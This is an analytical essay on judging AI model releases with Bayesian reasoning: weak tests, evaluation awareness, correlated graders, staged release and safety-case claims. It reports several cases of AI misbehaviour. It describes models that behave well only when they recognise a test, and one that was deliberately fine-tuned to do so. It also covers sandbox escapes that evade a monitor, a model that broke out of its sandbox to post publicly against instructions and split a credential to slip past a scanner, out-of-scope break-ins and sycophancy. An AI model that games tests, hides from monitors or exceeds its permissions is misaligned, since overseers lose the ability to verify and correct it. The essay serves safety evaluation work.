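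Other researchers have found a similar pattern in another model, the open-weight Qwen3-32B. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examines the model's written reasoning on a set of safety prompts. When the model reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. A single figure for "awareness" would combine these two beliefs, even though they are associated with very different rates of compliance.

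Hsu and Arnesen's results are good evidence against assuming that tests always make models look safer than they are, but weaker evidence that awareness of being tested is harmless. Telling a model that it is in an evaluation may change nothing if it already suspected so, whereas Apollo's experiments also removed the suspicion. The comparison also requires decisions that come up often enough in real use to study, and break-ins do not. Finally, the study may not have included any model of the kind that the floor describes. If each of the six models had an independent 5% chance of being one that would fail seriously, there would be a 74% chance that none of them was.

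A model that misreads a test and does badly produces a false alarm, which affects the developer's estimates differently from the miss produced when a model recognizes a test and hides its usual conduct. In the running example with a tenth of models flagged, suppose that a fifth of both the acceptable and the dangerous models that would have passed now fail because they misread the objective. The false-alarm rate rises from 9% to 27%, and the risk after a flag falls from 12% to 7%. The risk after a pass stays at 4.2% because acceptable and dangerous models are both a fifth less likely to pass.

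With a 10% threshold, this developer should now ignore flags, because acting on them will needlessly hold back many acceptable models. A developer who would hold models by default loses less. A pass is still equally strong evidence that a model is acceptable, but fewer acceptable models pass.

False alarms are also easier to correct. Each one leaves a transcript of apparent misconduct, and the developer can read the model's reasoning and repeat the scenario with a clearer objective. After a miss, nobody has a reason to look further because the transcript shows good behavior. However, clarifying the objective carries a risk. If the model conforms only under test, the clearer objective also shows it what it must do to pass.

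### The indistinguishability argument

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that behavior under test cannot by itself establish that a model is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended norms wherever it is used. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Every evaluation is finite, so it covers only some of the situations a model could meet.
2. The model's behavior can depend on a signal that is correlated with being in an evaluation. The signal doesn't have to identify tests perfectly, and could be as simple as the style of the prompts.
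3. Among the possible models is one that behaves in the evaluation exactly as an aligned model would, and behaves differently elsewhere.
4. The evaluator has only the model's observable behavior to go on.

The aligned model and the conforming model therefore produce every possible set of test results with the same probability. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so by Bayes' rule no result can change the odds that a model is one rather than the other. A new test of the same general kind would have the same problem.

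In the running example, suppose that of 1,000 models, 950 are acceptable, 25 would fail in deployment and misbehave under test, and 25 would fail in deployment but behave acceptably under test. A perfect test would remove only the 25 that misbehave under test. The other 25 would remain among 975 models, a risk of 2.6% that more testing could not change. With a 10% false-alarm rate, only 855 acceptable models would pass alongside those 25, which gives the 2.8% limit.

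Santos-Grueiro built a conforming model, which shows that one can exist. With ordinary fine-tuning, the small open model Llama-3.2-3B learned to comply perfectly when a prompt clearly signaled an evaluation and to behave differently when that signal was missing. This required no harmful content or unusual ability. The result supports the third premise but gives little evidence about how often normal training produces such a model.

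How often failing models conform matters most for a release decision. The argument shows that this share, a, could be above zero but doesn't estimate it. If only 5% of failing models conform, a pass can still lower the risk from 5% to 0.3%. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that behavioral tests are useless. They can find real failures and put limits on misconduct in the situations they cover. A conforming model also doesn't have to be deceptive, since it could have happened to learn good behavior only for prompts that look like tests.

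### Making tests harder to recognize

Realistic tests address the second premise. If nothing distinguishes a test from real use, a model can't behave differently in the two. Simulated deployment comes close to this on average, since the detector labeled simulated conversations as evaluations about as rarely as it did real ones.

The average could still hide the cases that matter. In a LessWrong discussion of the study, one reader asked whether the model's mentions of evaluation were concentrated in the situations most relevant to safety. If one conversation in 1,000 gave a model an opportunity for serious harm, and the model took all such conversations for tests, they would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the overall rate. The developer should therefore measure recognition separately in high-stakes scenarios.

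Small changes to a test may make models less likely to recognize it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examines several open-weight models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave. The plausibility of the task affected evaluation awareness more than the realism of the scenario. Removing instructions that prompted a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends keeping information about evaluations out of training data, so that models learn fewer cues for recognizing them.

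Even if a model couldn't recognize a test, it could pass and still misbehave after deployment. The Alignment Forum post *deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* points out that a model might behave well only where it thinks someone is monitoring it, even during real use. If a customer's data is too sensitive to store, for example, the model could conclude that nobody will read the logs and misbehave there. A model could also wait for an opportunity that no test can safely provide, such as control of a live bank account. The developer would have to include tests that appear unmonitored and accept that it can't simulate some opportunities.

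### Looking inside the model

The fourth premise fails if the evaluator can examine the model's internal activity as well as its behavior. Santos-Grueiro agrees that verifying alignment would require such information. Researchers can use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, to detect when the model recognizes a test without saying so. They can also steer the model by altering that activity to suppress its awareness of the test, and then repeat the test.

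Suppose half of all failing models conform during testing, and a probe catches 70% of them without adding false alarms. The share of failing models that always pass drops from 50% to 15%, and the lowest possible risk after a pass drops from 2.8% to 0.9%. That would meet a developer's 1% threshold if the behavioral test caught every other failing model.

Showing that a probe catches 70% is hard. The developer needs examples of models that conform only under test, and researchers built most of the available ones to have that flaw. A model that developed the flaw naturally might differ internally.

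Steering can also make the model less capable, which might itself explain any change in behavior. A commenter on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread, suggests comparing steering with random alterations that reduce performance by the same amount. If misconduct rises more when researchers suppress awareness than when they make these random alterations, awareness was probably reducing it. Anthropic has already used random alterations as controls, but another comment in the thread notes that it did not repeat all of its alignment evaluations with awareness suppressed.

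### Limiting what the model can do

A developer can also accept that it can't identify a conforming model and argue that such a model couldn't do serious harm. The argument holds if the model lacks the necessary skill or if something outside the model would stop it. But a model that recognizes a test of its skill might hold back, as already described. Outside barriers are more promising because they don't depend on the model's intentions.

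AISI's results suggest that one such barrier, automated monitoring, is getting weaker. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach and do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, code-named DERWENT, did so in 32%.

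The 45% overstates how often Mythos 5.2 escaped, because it leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If the model made an attempt in all the remaining runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version AISI tested also had its safeguards switched off. But the refusals happened during a test, so a developer worried about conforming models shouldn't count on the same refusals in real use. For those models, the 45% is more relevant than the 16%.

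The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. A developer can therefore close the easy ways out, so that any remaining escape would have to be complicated. The developer should then test the barrier with a model that is trying its hardest to get through, because the barrier's record against a cooperative model is almost no evidence of how it would perform against one that conformed only during the evaluation.

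## Combining weak evidence and releasing in stages

One pass on a weak test barely lowers the risk of serious failure, but several passes can add up. When the test in the running example flags a tenth of models, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.83. If a model passes nine such tests and the tests are independent, the developer can multiply the ratios:

odds of serious failure = 1/19 × 0.83⁹ ≈ 1/100

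Nine passes therefore lower the risk from 5% to about 1%, which just meets a developer's 1% threshold. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 2.65, which cancels about five passes, so a model with one flag would need about 15 passes to reach 1%.

Tests are independent if, among models with the same conduct, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of another. Real tests are rarely independent, because the same people often write them and the same software often scores them.

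### How shared blind spots undo the gain

If all nine tests measured exactly the same thing, passing all nine would be no more informative than passing one, and the risk would stay at 4.2%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about safeguards. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once only one time in 10 billion if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of their weaknesses.

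Most sets of tests fall between these extremes. If a developer averages the scores from k tests that each have validity r, and any two tests have a correlation of c with each other, then:

validity of the average = r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × c)

If nine tests with r = 0.3 correlate with each other only because they all track conduct, the correlation between any two of them (c) is 0.3 squared, or 0.09, and their average has a validity of 0.69. If c is 0.4, the validity is only 0.44, and adding more such tests could not raise it above 0.47.

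A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for AI graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which by a standard formula makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Judging sentences is a different task from judging conduct, but developers use similar models to score behavioral evaluations.

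A blind spot that every test shares is worse than a general correlation among the tests. Suppose a fifth of the models that would fail seriously have a fault that no test can reveal, perhaps because it appears only after days of continuous work. Those models pass as often as acceptable ones do, so no number of passes can bring the risk down to 1%. The floor set by models that recognize tests is one example.

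Additional passes can even raise the estimated risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the scoring software is broken and passes every model. Twelve passes in a row lower the model's estimated risk to about 1.8%, but after 30 passes it rises back to 3.4%. A working test that flags a tenth of models would probably have flagged this one by then, so each further pass makes it more likely that the software is broken.

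Researchers in software safety have found similar effects. Littlewood and Wright's *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007) shows that adding a different kind of argument can cut doubt about a claim by two-thirds, but that an entirely favorable second argument can also lower confidence. Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in a system will eventually lose confidence as favorable results accumulate.

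Evidence that rests on different assumptions is usually worth more than another test of the same kind. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes an argument that gives 90% confidence if its assumptions are true, with a 10% chance that they are false. Alone, it supports 81% confidence. A second argument of the same strength raises this to 85.5% if there is a 5% chance that both sets of assumptions are false, and to 89.1% if that chance is 1%. If the assumptions always fail together, the second argument adds nothing. Pairing a statistical test with a mathematical proof raises confidence to 98.1% if their assumptions are independent. A developer might be able to verify a simple barrier around a language model, though nobody can prove that the model itself is safe.

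### Checking dependence with models trained to misbehave

A developer can measure how dependent its tests are on each other by running them all on models it has deliberately trained to misbehave, then counting how often the tests miss the same model. If two tests each miss 40% of these models, they would both miss 16% if their errors were independent. A figure well above 16% shows that the tests share a weakness.

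The developer has to count the cases where all the tests fail together, because correlations between pairs of tests can be misleading. Suppose three tests each miss half of the bad models and every pair is uncorrelated. There could still be a quarter of the bad models that all three tests miss, or there could be none. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that disagreement among evaluators exposes their individual errors but not an error they all make.

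*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models suited to this purpose, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring one country's interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then tried to identify each behavior with various tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 30.9% when it also had summaries of audits by Petri, the automated tool mentioned earlier.

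Despite those averages, Petri helped the investigator find some behaviors. The investigator found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without it. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with Petri and 60 without. If runs succeed independently, one run with Petri and one without would find these two behaviors about 86% of the time on average, compared with 73% for two runs without Petri. Adding a test that does worse on its own can therefore be more useful than repeating the better test.

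On the models hardest to audit, however, 9 of 12 tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who checked only the easier models would have greatly overestimated what a combination of tools could do.

These checks can prove that tests share a blind spot but can't rule one out. Even if at least one test caught each of the 14 behaviors, the 95% upper bound on the share of behaviors that every test misses would be about 19%. Once the share reaches roughly that level, no number of passes can bring the risk in the running example down to 1%. The bound also applies only to faults that researchers implanted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such faults may be easier to find than ones that develop naturally, and that nobody knows which training method best imitates future models.

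### Any flag, a majority or an average

A developer with several test results should choose a rule for combining them before seeing the results. The table compares five rules for nine tests, each with r = 0.3, assuming normal distributions and tests that are related only through conduct. Each test flags a tenth of models, and the last column assumes a 10% threshold (L = 9b).

| Hold the model if | Failing models held | Acceptable models held | Gain over releasing every model |
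|---|---|---|---|
| Any test flags it | 91% | 55% | −0.11b |
| Two or more tests flag it | 68% | 21% | 0.11b |
| Three or more tests flag it | 38% | 6% | 0.12b |
| A majority of tests flag it | 5% | 0.2% | 0.02b |
| Its average score is in the worst 15% | 68% | 12% | 0.19b |

Holding back a model whenever any test flags it catches nearly all failures but also holds back more than half of the acceptable models. Bloomfield and Littlewood's two-part safety arguments work this way, since either part can defeat the claim. This rule suits tests with very few false alarms, such as one that flags only an actual break-in.

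A majority rule would rarely catch a dangerous model here, because it needs five flags out of nine and each test flags only about a quarter of failing models. Majority voting can also do badly when each voter is usually right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

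The average score does best because it uses how well a model did on the tests, not just whether it passed them. It holds the same share of failing models as the rule requiring two flags, with little more than half the false alarms. The difference is even larger at a 1% threshold, where the developer would otherwise hold every model. Releasing only models that pass all nine tests gains practically nothing, while releasing roughly the better half by average score gains about 0.34b. If the tests correlate at 0.4 with each other, that gain falls to about 0.07b.

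All nine tests here are equally valid, so equal weights are best. When tests differ, the developer should give more weight to those that predict well and overlap little with the rest. Few developers have enough past releases to estimate such weights reliably. Kohli also found that cleverer ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the right answers.

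Averaging is dangerous because eight good scores can outweigh one transcript of a model breaking into a network. A developer should average the ordinary scores but stop the release if there is direct evidence of a serious failure, whatever the average.

### When another test is worth buying

The value of another test is:

expected value of deciding with it − expected value of deciding now − cost of running it − cost of delay

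Suppose the developer with the 10% threshold has one test and is considering a second. If the developer holds a model whenever either test flags it, an independent second test adds about 0.004b, or a day or two's worth of b spread over 12 months. If the developer averages the two scores instead, an independent second test adds about 0.035b, or nearly two weeks' worth, but one whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the first test's adds only about four days' worth. A second test that takes a week would therefore be worth running only if it is fairly independent of the first and the developer uses the full scores rather than just the flags.

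The developer should value a series of tests as a whole, because a developer who judged each test separately would never run the first. At a 1% threshold, the first test alone is worth almost nothing, but nine independent tests together are worth about 0.34b.

It should also stop testing when the remaining tests are unlikely to change the decision. After two flags, the risk is 27%, and the model would need seven passes in a row to bring it back below 10%, so fixing the model is probably a better use of the time.

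### Limited release as a test

Releasing a model to a few users is also a test, and it measures conduct in real use directly. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that deploying a system whose safety is uncertain may be tolerable if feedback from real use can be relied on to reduce that uncertainty aggressively. Whether this works depends on three things:

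- **Exposure (e)** is the share of the total loss that a bad model causes before the developer can react.
- **Monitoring and rollback (m)** is the chance that the developer notices the problem during the limited stage and successfully withdraws the model.
- **Delay (h)** is the share of the gain that a slower release gives up.

If p is the probability of serious failure, the value of starting with a limited release is:

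(1 − p) × (1 − h) × b − p × L × (1 − m × (1 − e))

As before, full release is worth (1 − p) × b − p × L and holding is worth 0. So limited release beats full release when:

p / (1 − p) > h × b / (m × (1 − e) × L)

and it beats holding when:

p / (1 − p) < (1 − h) × b / ((1 − m × (1 − e)) × L)

Suppose the developer releases the model to 5% of users for a month, which gives up about 8% of the year's gain. Let e be 1% and m be 50%. With L = 9b, limited release is the best choice when the risk is between 1.8% and 17%. At the base rate of 5%, limited release is worth 0.65b and full release is worth 0.50b, a difference more than six times what the single weak test added.

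With L = 99b, limited release is best only when the probability that the model is bad is between about 0.2% and 1.8%. At a 5% base rate, a developer should still hold the model unless monitoring and rollback would stop at least 83% of bad models in time.

A limited release may cover too few tasks to reveal a rare failure. Suppose a dangerous model breaks into a network three times per million tasks and would do a million tasks in a year. The limited stage would cover only about 4,200 tasks and have a 1.2% chance of including a break-in. Assuming that m is 50% is therefore reasonable only if the developer can spot more common warning signs, such as attempts to get around access restrictions. A model that behaves well only when there are cues that it is being monitored might not show those signs either.

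Releasing in stages doesn't help when the harm is immediate or irreversible. If the whole loss occurs at the first failure (e = 1), or nobody can withdraw the model (m = 0), a limited release has the same expected loss as a full release but a smaller gain. It is therefore never the best option, and the developer has to choose between releasing the model fully and holding it back. This applies to publishing a model's weights, even to a small group if the weights could leak, and to a model that might give one user workable instructions for a biological weapon.

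When a limited stage goes well, the developer has to decide how far to expand. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates this for self-driving vehicles with conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier. If an assessor is 92% sure that a system will never fail, a period without accidents supports 95% confidence that about five times as much further operation will also be free of accidents.

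By the same method, a developer who is 95% sure that its model will never break in, and who accepts a 1% risk at each stage, can increase the model's total use by about 70% per stage. Going from 10,000 tasks to a million would take nine stages. But the combined risk over the nine stages could still approach 5%, which would exceed a 1% threshold for the whole year.

Bishop and colleagues warn that a growing fleet soon exceeds the amount of operation this confidence covers. If the number of vehicles rises steadily, five times as much further operation takes only about 1.45 times as long as the period already completed. The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and a single accident invalidates it. AI developers update their models often, and early users may be unlike later ones, so these stage sizes are best treated as upper limits.

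### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was so eager to please that it validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard test results looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to release the update based on the favorable test results and user data.

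Those numbers were much weaker evidence than they seemed. The standard tests did not measure sycophancy, so good scores gave almost no information about it. Users' approval may even have been a warning sign, because people often like agreeable answers. Suppose 90% of sycophantic updates would please trial users, compared with 60% of sound ones. A favorable trial would then raise the probability of sycophancy from 5% to 7%. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded.

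The trial was a limited release, but its measurements could not reveal this failure. In the formula, m was close to zero, so a clean result was no reason to expand the release.

The testers' unease could have justified a delay. If testers felt uneasy three times as often about bad updates as about good ones, their unease would raise the chance that this update was bad from 5% to 14%. With L = 9b, OpenAI should then have held the update. If the failure was less serious, with L = 3b, releasing the update would have been better than canceling it, but testing it for sycophancy first would still have been worthwhile. A test that caught 80% of sycophantic updates and wrongly flagged 10% of good ones would have added about 0.24b. A week's delay would have lost about 0.1b, because OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates in about a year, so each lasted roughly ten weeks.

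The likelihood ratio of three is a guess, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. If they nearly always have some complaint, ignoring this one was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. But the case for running a quick test doesn't depend much on the exact ratio.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began rolling back to the old version, which took about a day. The rollback limited the damage but could not undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over behavioral problems even when the evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback, which should help if someone looks for the right problems.

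### OpenAI's paused long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI gave some staff access to an unreleased model designed to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into pieces that the scanner would not recognize.

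OpenAI paused access, which is consistent with the calculation. If a model that would fail seriously is ten times as likely as an acceptable one to break out of a sandbox during limited use, the escape raises the risk of serious failure from 5% to 34%. With L = 9b and the earlier monitoring figures, limited release is only better than holding if that risk is below 17%.

During the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

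The calculation could support that decision too, mainly because of the better monitoring. If m rose from 50% to 80%, limited use would be acceptable up to a 33% risk, so the model would only have needed to become slightly safer. The calculation would not support a full release, because the limit for that is still 10%.

OpenAI also reports that improving the model's results on the incident-based tests led to safer conduct in real use. This is encouraging because most evaluations lack such a link. But OpenAI gives no figures, and it changed the training and the monitoring at about the same time, so the tests' predictive validity remains unknown. Replaying known failures also can't show how the model would behave in a new kind of situation.

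Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI for pausing but argues that it mostly got better at catching the model's attempts, without removing the model's tendency to make them. In the formula, this means OpenAI raised m more than it lowered p. That is enough for limited use while the monitor works, but a more capable successor might find ways around the monitor. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face a day after publishing its account. The break-in happened during a separate security evaluation, so it doesn't show that the restored safeguards failed, but it does show that a clean record in one setting did not extend to another.

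Some of the effects were also irreversible. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen the model's method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The method was harmless, but if the model had posted a stolen password or a working cyberattack, closing the post would have come too late.

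## Stating an evidence threshold in a safety case

A developer that has worked out the risk of a release still has to show a reviewer, such as a board member, an outside evaluator or a regulator, that its evidence was good enough. The reviewer needs a numerical claim and a list of events that would end the approval. A statement like "The model passed our alignment assessment and we consider the risk low" isn't enough, because almost nothing that happens later could prove it wrong.

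The evidence threshold is the weakest test result that would justify the release, given the base rate and the risk threshold. The earlier formula for the required likelihood ratio gives this threshold. With a base rate of 5% and a risk threshold of 1%, passing the test justifies release only if a model that would fail seriously in deployment is less than 0.19 times as likely to pass as an acceptable one.

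### What the claim has to contain

| Part | What the developer writes down | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The event that would make release a mistake | Whether two people agree on which past incidents count |
| Use | The users, tools, period and amount of use | Whether real use stays within these limits |
| Risk threshold | The highest acceptable probability of failure | Whether the developer fixed it before testing |
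| Base rate | A range, with the record behind it | The list of past releases and incidents |
| Validity | Detection and false-alarm rates, with their uncertainty | Which models the developer measured them on |
| Resulting risk | A central figure and both ends of the range | The arithmetic |
| Withdrawal | The events that end the approval | Whether anyone would notice them and could act |

Real incidents are a good check on the definition of failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real outside organizations during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In the running example, a serious failure is a break-in at another organization that nobody told the model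 to commit. Reviewers could disagree about whether these four cases count, because nobody had authorized an attack on a real company, but the models had been instructed to attack what they took for a simulated target. The victim suffers the same damage whether or not the model knows the target is real, so the definition should include break-ins by mistake.

The claim also needs a cutoff date and a list of known evidence that the developer hasn't examined. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers events up to July 15. On August 4, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had exceeded the permitted scope of a security test, affecting real people and organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic released its risk report ten days after AISI's disclosure without having reviewed those transcripts,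 and published its assessment of them on October 23. That rate is too high to leave out of an estimate for ten weeks without a prominent warning.

### A claim for the running example

Suppose the developer has a 10% risk threshold and its model has passed the evaluation that flags the worst-scoring tenth. Its claim could read:

> We estimate a 4% probability (plausible range 1% to 16%) that this model will break into another organization's computers without authorization, deliberately or by mistake, over 12 months and up to a million tasks on our own servers. We set a limit of 10% before testing. Our base rate is 5% (range 2.5% to 15%), from 18 comparable releases with no known failure. Across those releases, evaluation scores correlated at 0.3 (95% interval −0.19 to 0.67) with how often models got around access restrictions. We infer that the evaluation flags about 25% of models that would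 fail and about 9% of acceptable ones. We will withdraw the model after any break-in, or after any evidence at least 2.5 times as probable from a model that would fail as from an acceptable one. New tools, further training or release of the weights will require a new claim.

The range combines the extreme values of the base rate and r. With a base rate of 2.5% and an r of 0.67, the risk after a pass is about 1%. With a base rate of 15% and an r of −0.19, it is about 16%, because the negative correlation means a pass slightly raises the risk. The base rate and r are unlikely to both be at their extremes, so the range is probably too wide.

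The main weakness of the claim is that the evaluation adds almost no support to it, since the developer would have released the model untested. A reviewer should therefore spend most of their time on the 18 earlier releases, asking how the developer chose them and how it would have found out about a failure.

A more cautious developer might require the risk to be below 10% even at the top of the base-rate range. A pass would then need a likelihood ratio below 0.63, but this test's ratio is 0.83. To reach 0.63 while flagging a tenth of models, the evaluation would have to catch 40% of the models that would fail, which requires an r of about 0.7. A pass on the current test is therefore enough evidence for a developer who decides on the central estimate, but falls well short for one who wants the whole range covered. At a 1% risk threshold, it would not be enough for either developer.

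The claim also depends on two assumptions that the developer hasn't tested. The developer measured the evaluation against minor misconduct and assumed that break-ins follow the same pattern. It also assumed that models don't recognize the test, though this assumption matters little here. If half of the models that would otherwise fail always pass because they recognize the test, the risk after a pass rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because the test provided little protection to begin with.

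The likelihood ratio of 2.5 in the withdrawal condition is the one that would raise the probability of failure from 4.2% to 10%. A reviewer can't easily check a likelihood ratio when an incident happens, and a developer under pressure will be tempted to argue that the ratio falls just short of 2.5. It would be better to name qualifying events in advance, such as the model getting around an access restriction and then hiding that it did so.

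### How Anthropic argued its case in August 2026

Anthropic's report is the most detailed public attempt at an argument of this kind. Its section on misalignment, which means roughly that a model's internal reasoning departs from what its developer intended or a reasonable person would accept, divides the risk into three parts. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think its models have. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behavior across many situations, so training or testing ought to reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each part:

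risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this formula is true by definition, so it helps only if somebody can estimate its terms. Anthropic rates most of them in words. Its eight main claims include no rating of the middle term for unknown pervasive misalignment, which is the harm such misalignment would do if it existed.

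The first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving signs. This is based on evidence that current models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing the right moment to misbehave. Most of the other claims depend on this one, because finding no sign of dangerous misalignment is reassuring only if a misaligned model would have left signs. Anthropic accepts that many of them would fail if this claim were wrong, and lists that possibility first among the limitations of its argument.

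A rough calculation shows how much depends on the first claim, that models lack strong covert capabilities. Anthropic gives four reasons to think that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It rates two as making such misalignment "unlikely" and two as making it only "somewhat unlikely". Suppose a reader starts at even odds, takes those phrases to mean 10% and 25%, and treats the four reasons as independent. Together, the reasons lower the probability of misalignment to about 0.14%. But if there is a 10% chance that models do have strong covert capabilities, and the four reasons provide no evidence in that case, the probability is 5.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the case in which models have these capabilities.

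### Which steps need a high detection rate

Some of Anthropic's claims depend on a test or monitor catching most dangerous models, while others rest mainly on what Anthropic believed before testing.

| Anthropic's claim | Its rating | What the claim mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Capability tests in which the model doesn't hold back |
| 2. Harm from known misalignment | Low | Finding past incidents and reading them correctly |
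| 3.1–3.3. Unknown pervasive misalignment, judging by earlier models, experiments and training | Unlikely or somewhat unlikely | The prior |
| 3.4. The same, given the alignment assessment | Unlikely | The assessment's detection rate |
| 4. Harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment | Low | Mostly the prior |
| 5. Safeguards against known and context-dependent misalignment | Likely to work | The monitoring's detection rate |
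| 6. Safeguards against unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely to work | Safeguards that still work after detection has failed |
| 7. The list of threats | Sufficient | Judgment about what it leaves out |
| 8. Misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | Low | The prior, mainly on attackers' skill and motives |

Claim 3.4 depends on the alignment assessment, which is the behavioral evaluation in this argument. How good the assessment has to be depends on the earlier claims. If the prior evidence puts the probability of unknown pervasive misalignment at 5% and the goal is 1%, the assessment must catch more than 81% of misaligned models, even with no false alarms. If the prior evidence already puts the probability at 1%, the conclusion would hold even if the assessment caught none of them. Without a number for the prior, a reader can't tell which situation Anthropic is in.

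Anthropic argues that models' awareness of being tested only partly weakens the assessment. Mowshowitz replies that it could weaken it considerably, and much more for a dangerous model. He is right that the effect on dangerous models is the relevant one, because a detection rate is the share of those models that the assessment catches. Showing that the typical model behaves the same when it suspects a test doesn't establish that a dangerous one would. He also worries that a developer who knows what the assessment measures will end up training toward it, a concern that Claude raised when Anthropic had it review the report.

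Claim 5 depends on monitoring during use. Anthropic expects a model that was trying to cause harm to need many attempts, and monitoring needs to catch only one. A monitor with a 20% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, has a 99% chance of catching at least one of 20. Attempts on an unmonitored system would raise no alarm, however many there were. For harm that can't be undone, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, catching a later attempt doesn't help if an earlier one succeeded. Mowshowitz doubts that such attempts would stand out from the lesser misconduct that Anthropic already sees and tolerates.

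Anthropic's search for past break-ins gives some idea of how well the company finds misconduct in its own records. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents. That scan missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, where Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while collecting material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and this process found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

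The wider search is good evidence that there were few other incidents of this kind, but weaker evidence of a high detection rate. Even a search that misses half of all incidents has about a 1 in 16 chance of finding four out of four. The search started from signs of internet access, so it wouldn't have found sabotage inside Anthropic's own systems, which is the main concern of the misalignment section. It also came months after the events, but claim 5 requires monitoring that works in time to prevent the harm.

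### From "very low" to "low"

Like Axios, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating between February and August 2026 because of recent security incidents. In the report, Anthropic gives a slightly different reason. It still concludes that its claims, taken at face value, make the risk very low, but it chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain.

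Doubt about whether an argument is sound can matter more than the risk it estimates. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if Anthropic's reasoning is sound and 10% if it isn't. With a 1% chance that the reasoning is unsound, the total risk is 0.2%. If the incidents raise that chance to 5%, the total triples to 0.6%, even though the argument itself hasn't changed. Raising the rating was therefore the right response to finding out that models had been on the open internet unnoticed for months.

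But a reader can't tell from the change in wording whether the risk went up by half or tenfold, or how many more incidents would raise the rating above "low". Mowshowitz also notices that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the total couldn't have been "very low". Because a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts, this inconsistency would be obvious if the risks were given as numbers.

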